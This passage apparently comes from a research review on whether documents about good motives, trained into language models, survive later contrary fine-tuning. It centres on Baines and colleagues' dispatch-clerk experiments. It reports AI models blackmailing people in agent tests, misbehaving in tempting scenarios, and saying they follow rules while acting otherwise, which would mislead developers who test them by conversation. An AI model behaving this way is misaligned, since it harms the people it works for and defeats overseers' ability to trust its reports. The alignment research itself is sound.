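In the refusal experiments, later training eroded good behavior without opposing it. Training that rewards or demonstrates the opposite of what the model learned earlier is a harder test of a good prior. Baines and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind, varying how much text about a motive their models were trained on and how clearly later examples supported or contradicted that motive.

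### Two motives for the same choice

In the invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. One kind of clerk follows a charter. A crew qualifies if its skill matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. The charter never mentions cost. The other kind of clerk maximizes profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

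The two motives often lead to the same choice. In one training example, three sailors must make a five-day voyage of difficulty 4. The Kest crew quotes 405 coins in total, and the next cheapest quotes 510. Kest is also the only crew with a skill rating of at least 4. Kest is therefore the correct answer under either motive, and the example gives that answer without reasons.

Baines and colleagues started from the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base models and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. They trained each model on an equal mix of ordinary pretraining text and synthetic memos, audits, textbook chapters and similar documents about clerks with one of the two motives. They trained control models on only the ordinary text. All the models then received the same general instruction training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments. The test used 3,000 assignments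 on which the two motives led to different choices. The crew that the charter required cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

### What 164 examples changed

The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew after training on 190 million tokens about one motive. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter | All favor the charter |
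|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% | 98% / 0% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% | 98% / 0% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% | 92% / 1% |

When every example was ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the model's choices. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor profit cut the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter from 90 to 13 percent. In the other direction, 164 examples favoring the charter cut the profit-trained model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent. That model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, although Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals.

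The contrary training was stronger than the figure of 2 percent suggests, because the other 8,028 examples gave no information about which motive was right. All 164 examples that did favored the profit motive. Suppose a charter-following clerk picks the cheapest crew by mistake in 10 percent of conflicts, and a profit-maximizing clerk picks it in 90 percent. Each contrary example then makes the profit motive nine times likelier relative to the charter. Two of the 164 would be enough to outweigh starting odds of 13 to 1 for the charter, which is roughly what the model showed after ambiguous training.

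The charter documents lost much of their effect relative to the control, which is more surprising. According to the formula for the best policy, a better prior multiplies the odds of good behavior by the same factor whatever the reward. Compared with the control, the charter documents multiplied the odds of choosing the charter over profit by about 19 after ambiguous fine-tuning, but by only about 3 after the contrary examples. The effect of the profit documents was more consistent with the formula, with a factor of about 12 before the contrary examples and 10 after. The formula is only a rough guide here because fine-tuning on examples does not optimize the penalized objective.

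In another version, 80 percent of the examples were ambiguous, 10 percent favored the charter and 10 percent favored profit. Most of the documents' effect disappeared, although a prior that broke ties should have decided the outcome when the evidence was evenly balanced. The model may have learned that the right choice is sometimes the charter and sometimes profit, which is what the examples showed.

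The contrary examples also made the charter-trained model sensitive to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After fine-tuning with the 164 profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

### More documents or clearer examples

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment across a grid. One axis ran from heavy reading about profit to heavy reading about the charter, and the other from examples that favored profit to examples that favored the charter. Moving along the second axis changed behavior much more. These are some of the results for models that read about the charter:

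| Model | Tokens about the charter | Chose charter, all examples ambiguous | Chose charter, 2% favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

Training on more documents about the charter helped considerably when the examples were ambiguous, at least in the Gemma models, but it gave almost no protection against contrary examples. With 190 million tokens of these documents, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the charter 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the control. Increasing the amount from 190 million tokens to a billion improved GLM-4.5-Air's result by only four points. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the documents had no effect in any amount.

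Most of these figures come from a single training run. That matters little for a drop from 90 to 13 percent, but the differences of a few points in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also favors the examples in ways unrelated to the strength of a motive. The model was trained on them last, at a learning rate ten times higher than for the documents, and they had the same form as the test questions. A hundred tokens of dispatch decisions therefore can't be treated as equivalent to a hundred tokens of a memo about dispatching.

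### Rules the examples never showed

A prior might still matter where later training gives no guidance. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples that followed the charter, but made sure that two of its seven rules, the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-breaking rule, never affected the answer. The documents had covered both rules.

Every model learned the five demonstrated rules, including the controls, which were not trained on the documents about the charter. On assignments that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The prior therefore partly made up for the missing demonstrations, but even the larger model got nearly half of these cases wrong, although nothing in its fine-tuning contradicted the rules.

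Some of this effect depended on worked examples in the documents. About half the documents applied the charter's rules to a particular case and reached a decision, while the rest only described the practice. After training on both kinds and then ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent with descriptions alone and 22 percent for the control. This suggests that describing good character may not be enough for situations that nobody can demonstrate.

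A second setting gave a worse result. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and logical operators such as AND are uppercase. After training on text about the language, the models trained on solutions that used four of its rules and never needed four others. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 percent after 1,024 examples, about a tenth of which were ordinary chat. Use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent, and in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model it fell from 48 to 9 percent. The solutions ran without errors or warnings, so they didn't break the other four rules, and leaving those rules out was enough to make the models use them less.

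Even unrelated training can override a curated prior. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, the advantage had disappeared. The document-trained model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the initial gap is weak evidence about which format works better, but the extra training makes the rapid loss more striking.

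By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their documents weakened but persisted through post-training. They used far more documents, and trained on them during pretraining or midtraining rather than through a small adapter added to a finished model. Either difference could explain why the effects lasted.

### Reinforcement learning on the same choices

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. This required a model that could reason, so they trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model on the documents and added the weight changes to Google's public chat version. The reinforcement learning used only ambiguous assignments, so a model earned full reward under either motive.

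The documents' effect should have survived this especially well, since the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. But it was only 8 points when the model answered without visible reasoning, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning. The charter-trained model and the control both mostly chose the cheapest crew.

The real fall may be smaller than those figures, because the paper's full results list charter rates of 40 and 20 percent for what seems to be the same supervised comparison. The control was also trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million. Still, the effect after reinforcement learning was small by either measure.

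One possible reason is that the two motives didn't earn equal reward in practice. Without room to reason, a model may find the cheapest crew more reliably than the crew the charter requires, or the reverse. Training would then favor whichever rule the model applied more accurately, just as PPO usually favored the more accurate answer format in *Echo Chamber*. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't report how accurately their models applied each rule.

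With visible reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and that effect shrank slightly after 256 training steps. The charter-trained model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. It isn't clear whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

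Models that had mostly stopped following the charter could still explain it. Baines and colleagues compared two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one fine-tuned on ambiguous examples alone and the other with the 164 profit examples. The two did about equally well on a quiz about the charter's seven rules, and listed its criteria about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to maximizing profit, for example when a fairness policy favored one supplier and another was cheaper. But in actual assignments, the version trained on ambiguous examples alone followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the version trained with the profit examples followed it 13 percent of the time.

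A developer who tested these two models only by talking to them would probably conclude that the prior had survived. It had survived in the sense that the model's knowledge was intact, but that isn't enough to support prior-anchoring, which is supposed to explain how models behave.

### More favorable results

Other work from 2026 suggests that the effects of training on documents are more durable. *Model Spec midtraining*, by Chloe Li and colleagues, trains models on documents about a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then fine-tunes them on examples of that behavior. In the published results, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68 percent of tempting agent scenarios before this training, 48 percent after fine-tuning alone, and 5 percent after training on the documents and then fine-tuning.

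Baines and colleagues closely reproduced those numbers, then replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2 percent bad examples (about 200 out of 10,000), misalignment rose from 6 to 31 percent in the model that had read the documents and from 44 to 65 percent in the model that hadn't. With 20 percent bad examples, the model that had read the documents was back at 67 percent, its level before any of this training. Another model, Qwen3-32B, didn't return to its original level until 80 percent of the examples were bad.

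Baines and colleagues emphasize how quickly misalignment rose, but these results also show that the documents protected against it. The documents lowered misalignment by 38 points when all the examples were good and by 34 points when 2 percent were bad, and the model with the documents did better at every mixture tested. The prior may have held up better here than in the dispatch experiment because most of the other examples supported the documents, whereas in the dispatch experiment they were neutral.

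They also repeated a simpler experiment, in which documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The models then trained on examples that favored cream cheese. If the documents shape what a model learns from those examples, one group should come to value affordability more generally and the other should become more pro-American. But the documents could also have that effect by themselves. To separate the two, Baines and colleagues calculated

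(T with both − T with fine-tuning only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

where T is the strength of the trait. A positive result means that the documents had a larger effect when the fine-tuning followed them. Across six models and two traits, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama it was 0.16 for America and slightly negative for affordability. Documents can evidently change how a model interprets later examples, but not dependably at this scale.

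Kutasov and colleagues report the strongest evidence of persistence. The benefit of their constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, and the two kinds of training seemed to reinforce each other. But the documents and the reward both encouraged harmless behavior. The comparable case in the dispatch experiment is the column in which every example favored the charter, where even the control reached 98 percent.

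Their explanation of why Claude 4 models blackmailed people fits the ambiguous case well. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so it taught the models little about how an agent with access to a company's email should behave. They considered whether the training had unintentionally rewarded blackmail and concluded that it mostly hadn't. Blackmail fell during reinforcement learning even in the model that hadn't read the documents, which one wouldn't expect if the reward were causing it.

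They also found that a model can learn surprisingly little from many examples of the right action. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, lowered misalignment only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In many of the original transcripts, the model had ignored the opportunity to misbehave. A model with good values might respond this way, but so might one that hadn't noticed the opportunity, so these examples may have been ambiguous in the same way as the assignment to Kest.

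The quarantine documents that O'Brien and colleagues tested affected how the model interpreted later training on harmful advice. The harmful examples fitted two interpretations, that the assistant is bad in general or that it is bad only in quarantine mode, and the documents favored the second. The model then behaved better outside quarantine mode, even on requests for risky advice, the subject of the harmful training, where misalignment was 21 percent with the documents and 49 percent without. This is not a counterexample to the finding that a little contrary training overrides a curated prior, because the prior limited what the harmful examples meant and didn't have to outweigh them.

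### What kind of anchoring survives

Together, these experiments support a narrower form of prior-anchoring, in which pretraining influences what a model does when later training fits more than one motive. For example, annotators who prefer honest answers reward both a model that values honesty and one that only wants approval, and no set of comparisons covers every situation in which the two would differ. A good prior might determine which of the two results from training.

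A prior that guides the model only where the reward gives no clear signal doesn't explain why RLHF survives a flawed reward, because a reward model that scores an exploit above an honest answer clearly favors the exploit. The dispatch results suggest that a modest amount of such feedback could overcome a carefully prepared prior. If so, developers have relied more on roughly correct rewards, or on gentle training, than on the prior.

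The fine-tuning in these experiments had no KL penalty, and a rough calculation suggests that adding a typical one would not have preserved the charter. The 164 examples lowered the log-odds of choosing the charter over profit by 4.4. According to the formula, reinforcement learning at β = 0.05 would produce the same shift if the cheapest crew scored 0.22 higher than the charter's crew. In the usual reward model, a gap that small means annotators prefer the cheapest crew about 55 percent of the time. A much stronger penalty could have made a real difference, because at β = 1 the gap would have to be 4.4, which corresponds to a preference of about 99 percent.

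Sampling wouldn't have been much of an obstacle here, though it can keep reinforcement learning from finding very rare behavior. The charter-trained model already chose the cheapest crew 7 percent of the time, so a group of 32 responses would include that choice at least once about 90 percent of the time.

A natural prior may also be stronger than one that researchers add late in training. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world so that ordinary pretraining would teach models little about it, and set the prices so that control models would split roughly evenly between the motives, a balance that is easy to tip. An aversion to blackmail absorbed from trillions of tokens might take far more than 164 examples to overcome. But the Qwen2.5 result is a reason for caution, because those scenarios involved familiar kinds of wrongdoing, and about 200 bad examples among nearly 10,000 good ones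 still raised misalignment fivefold.
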